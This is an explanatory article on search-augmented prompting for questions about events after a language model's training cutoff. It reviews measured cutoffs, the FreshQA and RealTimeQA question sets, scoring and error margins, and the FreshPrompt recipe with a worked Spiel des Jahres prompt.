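# Search-augmented prompting for questions about events after a language model's training cutoff

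## Why models need search results for recent events

A language model is a computer program that writes text using patterns it learned from a huge body of text. Its stored knowledge doesn't change after training ends, so it doesn't cover later events. Search-augmented prompting gives the model newer information. Software sends the user's question to a search engine, copies some of the results into the prompt (the text that the model receives as input) and asks the model to answer from them. This doesn't change the model itself, so the method works with almost any model and can bring in news from the same morning.

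### The training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no training data, since the data usually thins out before it stops. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a model specification page, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of August 2025. The model came out on November 24, 2025, so its reliable knowledge was about six months old at release. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, the page for a later model, gives May 2026 for both cutoffs and July 24, 2026 for the release. That gap is only about two months, but it grows for as long as people use the model, which Anthropic does not plan to retire before July 2027.

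Two cutoff dates for the same model can be confusing. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's table for developers lists February 2025, while its help article for the general public, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives July 2025. Both are probably right, with February marking the end of the model's reliable knowledge and July the end of its training data.

A model's declared cutoff date can also be wrong for a particular subject. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well several open models predicted each version. They called the month whose text a model predicted best its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and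 colleagues traced such mismatches to the web crawls that make up much of the training data. New crawls contain a lot of old text, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ by a few words, so the data can contain several old versions of an article alongside the current one.

Those were early open models, but newer ones have similar trouble. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked many models 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 and looked for the date when each model's answers abruptly got worse. For xAI's Grok-4 the drop came in late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff that xAI declares. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it came in September 2023, although they list its declared cutoff as July 2024. The GPT-OSS-120B date is less reliable because the model also did poorly on older questions, which made the drop smaller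 and harder to find. Asking a model for its cutoff does not help, since Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021.

A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff. In *FRESHLLMS*, which introduced the FreshQA question set and the FreshPrompt method, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2024) found signs that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to data from after their official cutoffs. It seems safest to treat a cutoff as an approximate range of months, since a model may or may not have learned about an event from a few weeks after the stated date.

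### What a model does with a post-cutoff question

A post-cutoff question is one whose correct answer depends on something that happened or changed after the training cutoff. It may concern a new event, such as a shooting or a flood, or an older question whose answer has changed, such as who governs Pennsylvania. A question prompted by the news can still have an old answer. In the week that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, for example, a news quiz asked what year the browser had first appeared, which a model with much older data could answer. *REALTIME QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) takes its test questions from such quizzes and estimates that roughly a tenth of them are of this kind.

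A model that is asked a real question about events after its training cutoff, without search results, may refuse to answer, give a stale answer (one that was once correct but no longer is), or give an old answer that is still correct.

Refusal is the safest of these, and models differ widely in how often they do it. When Vu and colleagues asked questions whose answers usually change within a year, GPT-4 refused 60% of the time and ChatGPT 16%. Pęzik and colleagues found a similar spread among later models. On questions about events after the last drop in each model's knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 95% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B about a third, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B about one in eight. Their prompt told every model to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer, so refusals are probably rarer in ordinary use, without that instruction.

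In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ended in September 2022, who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It gave an outdated answer, naming Wolf, who was governor at the time of the cutoff, instead of Shapiro. Some models attach a warning to such answers, such as "as of my knowledge cutoff date", which at least gives the reader a reason to check.

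A correct answer to a question about recent events is weak evidence that a model has recent information, because an outdated answer can still be correct. Vu and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2020 and asked which show most recently won the Emmy for outstanding drama series. The model might answer "Succession", which won in 2020. That answer was correct when they were writing, because "Succession" had also won in the two most recent years, but the model had no information about those later ceremonies.

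A model may also invent an answer. Asked who coached the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2 replied with Bilić, a name that does not appear in the list of the club's coaches that Elbadry and colleagues compiled. An invented answer reads like a stale one, but it suggests that the model never properly learned the fact, rather than that the fact needs updating. Elbadry and colleagues tested six open models and found that the usual measures of a model's uncertainty were nearly useless for telling whether a fact had changed since training.

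A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, did better. This is surprising because a change after the cutoff does not appear in the training data, and the classifier might have been reacting only to the year in the question. To test this, pairs of models with different cutoffs were given identical questions, and the classifier tended to score the model whose training predated the change far higher. The evidence covers only four kinds of fact (heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners). Even if the result holds more widely, the classifier can only signal that a fact has changed and cannot supply the new one.

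Some questions do not look time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose knowledge they date to about October 2023, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for intervention. The level was the limit the European Union had set in February 2024. The model answered from older, less strict American standards without indicating that its information might be out of date, so a user who did not suspect that the rules had changed would have no reason to check.

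Retraining would fix these problems for a while, but Pęzik and colleagues explain that major updates are rare because retraining large models often is impractical, and adding new data to a finished model can damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This damage may be avoidable. In *Dynamic language understanding*, Gribovskaya, Lazaridou and Kočiský report updating models on news articles without full retraining or catastrophic forgetting. But no training schedule could keep up with a stock price, an example from Vu and colleagues. Gribovskaya and her co-authors also found that adding new articles to a searchable collection let a system adapt quickly, though a system built on an outdated model still did worse than one built on a retrained model.

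### The parts of a search-augmented answer

A search-augmented answer has five parts, in this order: the query, the search engine, the selected results, the prompt and the reply. One example begins with a question that Kasai and colleagues collected in June 2022, about which national park had suffered flooding, mudslides and evacuations after historic rainfall.

The query, which is the text sent to the search engine, was the question itself. The search engine, a version of Google restricted to three news sites, returned up to ten articles. The researchers' software kept the top five, including one from June 14 headlined "Yellowstone National Park flooding 'still raging'". It then built the prompt by placing the opening of each article, with its date, before the question. OpenAI's GPT-3 had answered Yosemite without the articles, but with this prompt it answered "Yellowstone National Park".

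The Yosemite reply is an example of closed-book answering, in which a model answers from what it retained in training, without search results. Researchers call answering with search results open-book. The basic experiment in this field is to run the same model both ways, which separates what the search contributed from what the model could already do, including lucky guesses.

A snippet is the short extract of a page that a search engine shows under a result. Evidence means one retrieved item as it appears in the prompt, typically with its source, date, title and text. Depending on the system, the text may be a snippet, a paragraph from the page or the opening of an article.

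Any step can fail, and an error in an earlier step can spoil the reply. When Kasai and colleagues asked which country had just been declared "bankrupt" by its own government (Sri Lanka, in July 2022), the search returned articles about a bankrupt gun manufacturer and struggling American hotels, and GPT-3 answered Venezuela. They also asked what the US tax authority had announced that week. The results included a five-month-old article about the start of the tax season, and GPT-3 repeated its contents as if they were news. Search gives a model a chance to answer correctly about recent events, but outdated information can then come from the search results as well as from the model's training data.

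### From many answers to a single call

Today's methods descend directly from a March 2022 DeepMind paper, *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya et al.). Earlier systems that consulted outside documents mostly needed special training to use them. Lazaridou and colleagues instead used few-shot prompting with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. They started the prompt with 15 worked examples, each consisting of a passage of evidence, a question and an answer, and had the model continue the pattern.

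They sent each question to Google word for word, downloaded the top 20 pages and cut the text into paragraphs of six sentences. They ranked the paragraphs by a simple measure of word overlap with the question, then gave Gopher the top 50 one at a time and sampled four answers from each, for 200 candidates in all. They then reranked the candidates to choose the final answer.

Lazaridou and colleagues reranked answers using several probabilities, because p(a | q, p), the probability that the model assigns to answer a given question q and paragraph p, did worse on its own once the number of paragraphs passed a certain point. They suspected that the model was giving high probability to wrong answers merely because they appeared in the paragraph. The most informative addition was p(q | p, a), the probability of the question given the paragraph and the answer. If an answer is right, the question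 should be a natural one to ask about that paragraph.

Gopher's training data ended in November 2020, so the researchers also tested it on 80 questions about facts from 2021 and later. Search results helped, but Gopher still did worse on these questions than on the full set. The researchers suggested that information stored in the model conflicted with the evidence it was given. With only 80 questions, the result is only suggestive, though the same conflict appears in much of the later work.

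Two shortcomings of the procedure shaped later work. One was that sending the question word for word works badly when the answer requires linking several facts. One test question asked how a certain woman's mother was related to the man who was emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974, and no single page is likely to address that in those words. Self-Ask, a method that Press and colleagues published later in 2022, used worked examples to teach a model to split a question into simpler sub-questions, which Google Search then answered.

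The other shortcoming was cost. Kasai and colleagues, also in 2022, fitted all the evidence into one GPT-3 prompt by keeping only the title and first two paragraphs of each of five articles. They also included the dates of the question and of each article to help the model tell old news from new.

FreshPrompt, which Vu and colleagues tested in 2023, reduces the work further by using only the search results page, including its snippets, without opening the linked pages. It needs one search and one call to the model per question. Vu and colleagues said they left the Lazaridou method out of their comparisons because it needs 50 calls per question, so their results do not show how much accuracy, if any, FreshPrompt loses by making fewer calls. They also acknowledged that relying on a single search is a limitation and that splitting the question and searching several times might work better.

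FreshPrompt ran one fixed search before the model saw the question, but in today's assistants the model decides when to search and which pages to open. Anthropic's *Models overview*, for example, describes web search and web fetch as tools that developers can give a model.

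## Choosing test questions and scoring the answers

To measure whether search results help, researchers need questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. Much of the work on recent events uses two public question sets, FreshQA and RealTimeQA. FreshQA's maintainers keep the same questions and update the answers, while RealTimeQA had new questions every week.

### FreshQA

FreshQA contains 600 questions, which Vu and colleagues collected from other researchers and from paid freelancers. They use 500 as the test set and keep 100 for future development work. The test set started with 125 questions of each type:

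| Type | How often the answer changes | Example | Answer when the paper came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Six |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? | Dorfromantik |
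| False-premise | Not applicable | Which round of the 2022 Australian Open did Novak Djokovic lose in? | None, because the organizers did not let him play |

A question can change type. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues were writing, but it would become fast-changing if he married again.

The questions also come at two levels of difficulty. A one-hop question, such as who the CEO of Tesla is, contains everything needed to look up the answer. A multi-hop question needs an intermediate step. For example, a model has to identify the Wimbledon women's champion before it can say which country she plays for.

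Only some of FreshQA's questions are about events after the model's cutoff, so an overall score can be misleading. In 2023, GPT-4 without search got 28.6% of the test set right under the stricter of FreshQA's two scoring rules. It got 64.3% on never-changing questions, but only 12.0% on fast-changing and 4.0% on slow-changing ones. A comparison of search methods should therefore give the score for each question type.

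People update the answers by hand. For each question, Vu and colleagues recorded a supporting web page, other acceptable answers (such as different names for the same person) and a date for the next review. They left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week.

### Strict and relaxed scoring

Under relaxed scoring, a reply gets credit if its main answer is right, even if it contains errors elsewhere. Under strict scoring, every other statement in the reply must also be right and current. Vu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about who won the largest prize from a single tournament in tennis history. A model replied that Novak Djokovic won it at the 2021 Australian Open. Djokovic is the right answer, so the reply passes relaxed scoring. But he won the prize at the 2022 ATP Finals, so the reply fails strict scoring.

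Both rules require a reply to commit to an answer, so a refusal scores no better than an invented answer. They also require a reply to a false-premise question to point out the false assumption. For example, "zero" gets no credit as an answer to how many times Jeremy Corbyn has served as British prime minister, because it doesn't explicitly say that he never held the job. Both rules usually reject approximate numbers too, so "over 20" was wrong when Colleen Hoover had published 25 books.

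Under strict scoring, a correct answer can fail because it includes a warning about the training cutoff. One reply gave the number of United Nations members as 193, as of September 2021. The number was still right, but the reply failed because it left unclear whether the information was current. The same warning didn't count against a reply about the first footballer to score 100 international goals, since that fact can't change.

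Vu and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of hallucination, meaning statements the model made up. Without search, GPT-4 had a large gap, scoring 46.4% under relaxed scoring and 28.6% under strict scoring. However, they report that many of its replies opened with a cutoff warning, so part of the gap probably reflects caution rather than hallucination. Relaxed scoring is the simpler way to check whether a model found the answer, but strict scoring is closer to what a reader needs, since someone who trusts the reply about Djokovic will also believe its error about the tournament.

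Two of the paper's authors independently marked the same 100 answers. They agreed on 99 under relaxed scoring and 96 under strict scoring, and all four disagreements under strict scoring involved false-premise questions. Outsiders might agree somewhat less often than two people who worked on the rules together.

Marking by hand is slow, and the whole study needed more than 50,000 human judgments, so Vu and colleagues wrote an autorater called FreshEval, a prompt that gets a language model to do the marking. The prompt contains the scoring rules, some marked examples, the question, the accepted answers and the reply. The model writes a short comment and then a verdict. FreshEval agreed with the two human markers 96.5% of the time on average under relaxed scoring and 96% under strict, about as often as they agreed with each other. Its lowest agreement was 90%, with one of the markers on false-premise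 questions under strict scoring.

FreshEval gives the marking model the accepted answers but no evidence about the reply's other claims. Under strict scoring, the model has to judge those claims from its training, which also has a cutoff. Adding search results to the marking prompt did not improve agreement with people, but it might for events after the marking model's cutoff. In their online instructions, Vu and colleagues still prefer human markers. They also recommend one version of GPT-4 over a later one that agreed slightly less with people, so anyone publishing a score should name the model that did the marking.

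### RealTimeQA

Kasai and colleagues took their questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Every Saturday they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions, together with Google results that participants could use or ignore, and they accepted entries until the next set came out. The questions are easy to answer with a search engine, since the researchers got 96.7% of 300 questions right using Google.

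The models answered questions in three settings. In ordinary multiple choice, the model picks one of the quiz's own options. In the "none of the above" setting, software replaces one option at random with that phrase, which becomes the right choice if the correct answer was removed. In the free-answer setting, the model gets no options. Its reply counts as an exact match only if it has the same wording as the reference answer, and a measure called F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

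Kasai and colleagues ran six baseline systems on 1,470 questions from June 2022 to June 2023. Besides GPT-3, they used RAG, a system with a smaller model trained to answer from retrieved passages, and T5, an older Google model. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Evidence | Multiple choice | "None of the above" | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Google results | 66.5 | 58.4 | 34.6 | 45.3 |
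| GPT-3 | Wikipedia from 2018 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 | None (closed-book) | 44.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| RAG | Google results | 46.9 | 37.9 | 17.5 | 22.1 |
| RAG | Wikipedia from 2018 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| T5 | None (closed-book) | 39.1 | 35.3 | 9.7 | 14.7 |

Google results raised GPT-3's multiple-choice score by almost 22 points and more than doubled its exact matches. Passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia did not help on either measure, so the benefit seems to depend on the evidence being recent. The two sources also used different search methods, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of recency. The model matters too, since RAG with the same Google results did only slightly better than GPT-3 without them.

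### Whether the sets are still current

RealTimeQA's weekly collection seems to have stopped. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the RealTimeQA data as running from June 2022 to January 2024, and extends it to September 2024.

Updates to FreshQA continued for longer. A May 2025 copy of the FreshQA page, held by the open-source project directory Ecosyste.ms, lists a version from May 6 and gives May 13 as the date of the next. It shows nearly weekly versions back to February 2024, apart from a break of almost seven weeks that winter. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects published results, lists a FreshQA version dated November 24, 2025, which is weak evidence that updates continued until at least then. It is unclear whether anyone still updates the answers in late 2026, so anyone who uses FreshQA now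 should expect to recheck them.

### Old questions and newer models

A question about a recent event no longer tests search once a newer model has learned the answer in training, a problem researchers call contamination. Glockner and colleagues demonstrated it by asking GPT-4 Turbo the RealTimeQA questions without evidence. The model did better on older questions than on newer ones, and its accuracy dropped sharply for questions from around March 2023. OpenAI gave its cutoff as December 2023, so this is another case where a model's knowledge of the news declined months before its stated cutoff.

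FreshQA shows a similar effect. GPT-4 without search scored 46.4% under relaxed scoring in 2023, and a later version with a later cutoff scored 63.0% in February 2024. Some of that rise may come from other changes, since Vu and colleagues had also updated the questions and switched from human markers to FreshEval. Still, a reader who saw only the score with search could easily have credited the search engine with questions that the newer model could answer without it.

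Every test needs a closed-book run, without search, as well as a run with search. If the closed-book score is already high, search can improve it only a little, and the test will barely distinguish a good search method from a poor one. RealTimeQA has this problem today with models such as Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026, long after the last RealTimeQA question.

A drop in closed-book accuracy at the cutoff can suggest that a model learned the older answers in training, but the absence of a drop proves little. Earlier work had found a clear drop after the cutoff on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. *Test of Time* (2026) found that this drop disappeared for the same models when a language model rewrote the problems. Questions about events that happened after the newest model came out are safer.

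Writing such questions by hand every week is a lot of work, which may be why the older sets are hard to maintain. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the job. Its software collects the past day's articles from about 30 news outlets and has GPT-4.1 write five multiple-choice questions about each. The same model then checks the questions and discards any that are vague or refer to "the article". One run in March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21. Each set gets a signature that records the date, the model and its settings, so other researchers can confirm they are using the same questions.

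Some of the questions test older facts. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample to be clear, but just 66% to be both clear and answerable only from that day's news. The reviewers often disagreed about freshness, so the 66% is a rough figure. One rejected question asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. GPT-4o got 60% right without seeing any article and 97% with the source article in the prompt. Questions about older facts probably help explain the 60%.

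Glockner and colleagues avoided contamination altogether by having a language model invent news events. Their dataset, NeoQA, consists of these events, articles about them and questions that a model can answer only from those articles. It is a good test of how well a model uses the articles it is given, but it can't test a complete search system because search engines can't find coverage of fictional events.

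### Expired reference answers

The reference answers can go out of date too. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions whose answers can change from five older question sets and compared their reference answers with current answers found by an automated web search. As of July 2025, the share of these questions with an outdated reference answer ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. In SelfAware, a set from 2023, the reference answer for the world's most populous country is still China, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

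Jiang and colleagues also found that eight models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the question set.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Human reviewers found that the automated search gave a correct answer only about 90% of the time, so some of the "outdated" answers may be search errors. The 64% for BoolQ seems too high, because its questions are yes/no and even random guesses would disagree with the reference answers only about half the time. GPT-4o-mini's 24% on Natural Questions is also suspicious, because it would mean that this small model knew the new answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, which may partly explain why its replies matched them.

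Outdated reference answers are a real problem because they make search look less useful than it is. A model with good search results is more likely to give the current answer and be marked wrong, while a model without search may get credit for an outdated one.

With FreshQA, the tester should use the version closest to the day of the test and report its date. A RealTimeQA answer belongs to a particular week, so it stays correct as long as the model is given the week the question is about. Kasai and colleagues allow later tests on old questions if the system uses only information that was available that week. This is hard to guarantee with an ordinary web search, which may return pages published later.

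### Multiple choice and exact matching

Multiple-choice scores overstate how many questions a model can answer, because random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time on average. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, GPT-3's closed-book score of 44.9% on RealTimeQA corresponds to being able to answer about 27% of the questions, and its 66.5% with Google results to about 55%.

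Even the corrected figures are probably too high, because a model can often rule out implausible options without knowing the answer. Glockner and colleagues suggest this is why GPT-4 Turbo stayed above 25% on news it could not have seen.

Exact matching has the opposite fault of rejecting correct answers. The reference answer to one RealTimeQA question is "UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson", so a reply of "Boris Johnson" would not count. In the first six weeks of RealTimeQA, GPT-3 with Google results scored about 69% on multiple choice and 29% on exact matching. When Kasai and colleagues read its free-form answers, they judged 52% to be correct.

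The fairest method is to ask for free-text answers and have a person or a tested autorater compare them with a list of accepted answers, as FreshQA does. Multiple choice is still useful for quickly comparing versions of one system, as long as readers don't take the score as the share of questions it could answer without options.

### How much a score can vary by chance

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a system gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Under the usual normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

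Take a system that scores 75%. On 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 71% to 79%. On 50 questions, the standard error is 6.1 points and the interval runs from 63% to 87%. That is too wide to tell a mediocre system from a very good one. The margins for other sizes are:

| Number of questions | Example | Margin at a score of 75% | Margin at a score of 50% |
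|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One week of RealTimeQA | ±15.5 points | ±17.9 points |
| 50 | A small private test | ±12.0 | ±13.9 |
| 125 | One FreshQA type | ±7.6 | ±8.8 |
| 500 | The FreshQA test set | ±3.8 | ±4.4 |
| 1,470 | The first year of RealTimeQA | ±2.2 | ±2.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Scores for a single FreshQA question type are much less certain than the overall score, and this includes the score for fast-changing questions, which matter most here.

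Comparing two systems on the same questions gives a more precise result, because only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose system A scores 75% and system B scores 78% on the same 500 questions, a difference of 15 questions. If B alone is right on 40 questions and A alone on 25, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, so the 3-point lead could be chance. If the counts are 25 and 10, the lead is still 3 points but the margin falls to about 2.3, and B is probably better. Readers can't work this out from the overall scores, so it helps if researchers publish the result for each question.

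These margins assume the questions are independent. OKBench has five questions per article, and a system that fails to find an article may get all five wrong, so the real margin is wider than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out marking errors and expired answers, which adding more questions won't fix.

### A checklist for a fair test

- Choose questions about events after the release of the newest model in the test. Include some never-changing and false-premise questions as a check, but report their scores separately.
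- Verify the reference answers on the day of the test and list every acceptable answer.
- Run each model with and without search. Run all the search systems at the same time, since Kasai and colleagues found that accuracy changed with the hour of the search, and save the results that each system retrieved.
- Ask for free answers, and choose strict or relaxed scoring before looking at any replies.
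- If a model does the marking, name its version and check a sample by hand, with extra attention to false-premise questions.
- Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
- Use several hundred questions if possible, give the margin of error and publish the result for each question.

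## Building the prompt: the FreshPrompt recipe

FreshPrompt turns a Google results page into a prompt. Vu and colleagues designed it in 2023 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The design consists mostly of small decisions about which parts of the page to copy and how to lay them out.

### From the question to the prompt

The software follows the same steps for every question:

1. Send the question to Google Search, word for word.
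2. Collect the organic results, which are the ordinary links that Google ranks. Also collect the answer box (the short answer that Google sometimes displays above the links), the entry from Google's knowledge graph (its database of facts about people, places and things), the related questions that other users search for, and questions and answers from sites where members of the public reply to each other.
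3. Turn each item into a record with five fields: source, date, title, snippet and highlighted words. The highlighted words are the ones that Google emphasizes in the snippet.
4. Sort the records by date, from oldest to newest.
5. Keep the n records nearest the end, which are the newest, and delete the rest.
6. Start the prompt with five demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked example with a question, some records and an answer.
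7. Add the new question, its records, the question a second time and the word "answer:", and let the model continue from there.

In the paper's notation, the list of evidence is E = {(s, d, t, x, h)}, where each record has a source s, date d, title t, snippet x and set of highlighted words h.

Steps 2 and 3 take little programming. Vu and colleagues used SerpApi, a company that copies Google results pages and returns them as structured data. SerpApi's developer documentation, *Google Organic Results API*, lists source, date, title and snippet among the fields available for each organic result, so the records need little more than new labels.

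The two models had different default settings, since both had a limit on how much text they could take in:

| Setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Organic results collected (o) | 10 | 10 |
| Related questions collected (r) | 2 | 3 |
| Crowdsourced questions and answers collected (a) | 2 | 3 |
| Records kept after sorting (n) | 5 | 10 |
| Demonstrations (m) | 5 | 5 |

The answer box and the knowledge graph can each add one record. GPT-4 therefore gets the newest 10 of up to 18 records, and GPT-3.5 gets the newest 5 of up to 16.

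Step 5 deletes records purely by age. It removes Google's top result if that page is older than the others, even if the page answers the question best. This is a reasonable risk for news, because older pages are more likely to be out of date. The risk is greater for old facts, because the newest pages may mention the subject only in passing.

The demonstrations come from a set of 15 that Vu and colleagues put aside when they collected FreshQA. Each answer contains reasoning about the records followed by a conclusion, a style known as chain-of-thought. A few of the questions have false premises, so the demonstrations also include examples of objections. Every answer opens with "As of today" and the current date, which the software fills in, so the demonstrations also give the model the date. Sample replies in the paper open the same way, apparently because the model copies the demonstrations.

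### A complete prompt

One of FreshQA's fast-changing questions is "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" The Spiel des Jahres is a German prize for the board game of the year. The answer was Dorfromantik when the paper came out, and it has changed three times since. According to BoardGameWire's *JinxO wins 2026 Spiel des Jahres* (2026), Sky Team and Bomb Busters won the next two prizes, and JinxO, a word association game by Martin Ang, won in July 2026. The German edition of JinxO is titled Dito!, which causes a problem discussed below.

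Suppose the search finds eight pages. Two are the jury's annual brochures, *Ausgezeichnete Spiele 2023* (Spiel des Jahres, 2023) and *Ausgezeichnete Spiele 2024* (Spiel des Jahres, 2024). Three are from July 2025 and report Bomb Busters' win: an article from BoardGameWire (2025), the jury's announcement (Spiel des Jahres, 2025), and a press release from the game's publisher, *Bomb Busters Game of the Year 2025* (Pegasus Spiele, 2025). The last three, about the 2026 prize, are the BoardGameWire report, Schneider's *"Dito!" is the Game of the Year 2026* (2026) in the magazine of the Swiss retailer Galaxus, and the jury's announcement (Spiel des Jahres, 2026), which shows no date.

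A cautious way to handle undated pages, like the one here, is to treat them as the oldest, so that an old page isn't mistaken for a recent one. With GPT-3.5's limit of five records, the software then deletes both brochures and the jury's 2026 announcement. The prompt below contains the remaining five records and one of the five demonstrations. The pages are real, but they don't come from a Google results page, so the prompt has no answer box or highlighting.

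```
query: When did Amazon become the first company worth over $3 trillion?

source: CNBC
date: 3 Jan 2022
title: Apple becomes first U.S. company to reach $3 trillion ...
snippet: ... company to hit a $1 trillion market cap ...
highlight: None

source: Barron's
date: 10 Nov 2022
title: When did Amazon market cap hit $1 trillion?
snippet: ... market capitalization topped out at roughly $1.9 trillion ...
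highlight: None

question: When did Amazon become the first company worth over $3 trillion?
answer: As of today, October 7, 2026, the most relevant information is
as follows. Apple reached $3 trillion in January 2022, when Amazon was
worth far less. Amazon was therefore not the first company to do so.

(four more demonstrations in the same format)

query: Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?

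source: BoardGameWire
date: 14 Jul 2025
title: Co-op designs continue to dominate board gaming's biggest prize ...
snippet: Bomb Busters triumphed amid strong competition from Eric Olsen
design Flip 7 ...
highlight: None

source: Spiel des Jahres
date: 15 Jul 2025
title: Spiel des Jahres 2025: Bomb Busters
snippet: The jury has chosen the co-operative bomb defusing game
'Bomb Busters' ...
highlight: None

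source: Pegasus Spiele
date: 22 Jul 2025
title: Pegasus Spiele Bomb Busters Game of the Year 2025
snippet: Pegasus Spiele is delighted that Bomb Busters has won the
German game award ...
highlight: None

source: Galaxus
date: 13 Jul 2026
title: "Dito!" is the Game of the Year 2026
snippet: A Swiss publisher wins the main prize with a party word game
from Indonesia ...
highlight: None

source: BoardGameWire
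date: 13 Jul 2026
title: JinxO wins 2026 Spiel des Jahres ...
snippet: Word association party game JinxO has been crowned the winner
of this year's ...
highlight: None

question: Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?
answer:
```

A good reply would be that JinxO, also known as Dito!, won in July 2026. But three of the five records support the stale answer, so a model that went with the majority would reply "Bomb Busters". The two newest records also seem to conflict, because the winner is Dito! in one and JinxO in the other, and neither snippet includes the fact that they are the same game. The jury's own headline, which gives both names, would have resolved this, but the software deleted that record because it had no date. GPT-4's limit of ten would have kept all eight pages.

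The Amazon demonstration is a shortened version of one in the appendix of Vu and colleagues' paper. Their answer also concludes that Amazon's market value has never exceeded $3 trillion, and it gives a peak of about $1.9 trillion in 2021. That was fine in 2023, but Amazon has since passed that peak, and the software puts the current date before the answer every time, even though the evidence still dates from 2022. The shortened answer relies only on Apple having been first, which can't change. Old demonstrations are worth checking for this problem before reuse, since an outdated one teaches the model to present old evidence as current.

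### The results in 2023

Vu and colleagues ran every system on April 26, 2023. These are the percentages of replies that passed strict scoring:

| System | All questions | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's top answer alone | 39.6 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 58.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with Self-Ask | 41.6 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 73.0 | 12.9 |
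| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0 | 46.4 | 60.8 | 80.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 28.6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 with Self-Ask | 47.8 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 |

FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's score by 47 points and GPT-3.5's by 30. As expected, the effect was largest on valid questions that depended on knowledge from 2022 or later, where GPT-4 went from 8.1% to 70.2%. GPT-4 with FreshPrompt still got about two in five fast-changing questions wrong.

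The 47-point gain under strict scoring overstates how many more correct answers GPT-4 found. Under relaxed scoring, which counts only the main answer, its score rose from 46.4% to 77.8%, a gain of about 31 points. The other 16 or so points come mainly from replies that already had the right main answer but failed strict scoring, often because of a cutoff warning. This is clearest on slow-changing questions, where GPT-4 without search scored 4.0% under strict scoring and 35.2% under relaxed scoring. With FreshPrompt, it scored 77.6% and 79.2%. A reply that opens with today's date doesn't carry a cutoff warning, so the opening phrase may account for part of the strict gain.

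FreshPrompt supplied demonstrations as well as search results, while the plain models received only the question. Plain GPT-4 had access to the current date, but plain GPT-3.5 did not.

Google's top answer is a useful baseline because it involves no language model. Vu and colleagues used the text of the answer box if there was one and otherwise the snippet of the first result. This method beat both plain models overall. Its weak point was questions with false premises, where it scored 11.3%, probably because a search engine looks for pages that match a question's words without checking its assumptions. Adding GPT-4 and the rest of the results page nearly doubled the overall score, so the model's reading of the evidence adds something that the search engine lacks.

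Self-Ask, which splits a question into simpler ones, had little or no advantage over FreshPrompt on multi-hop questions, where it should do best. With GPT-3.5 it scored 48.1% against FreshPrompt's 47.2%, a difference of one question, and with GPT-4 it scored 55.6% against 66.7%. On never-changing questions, GPT-4 with Self-Ask did even worse than GPT-4 alone.

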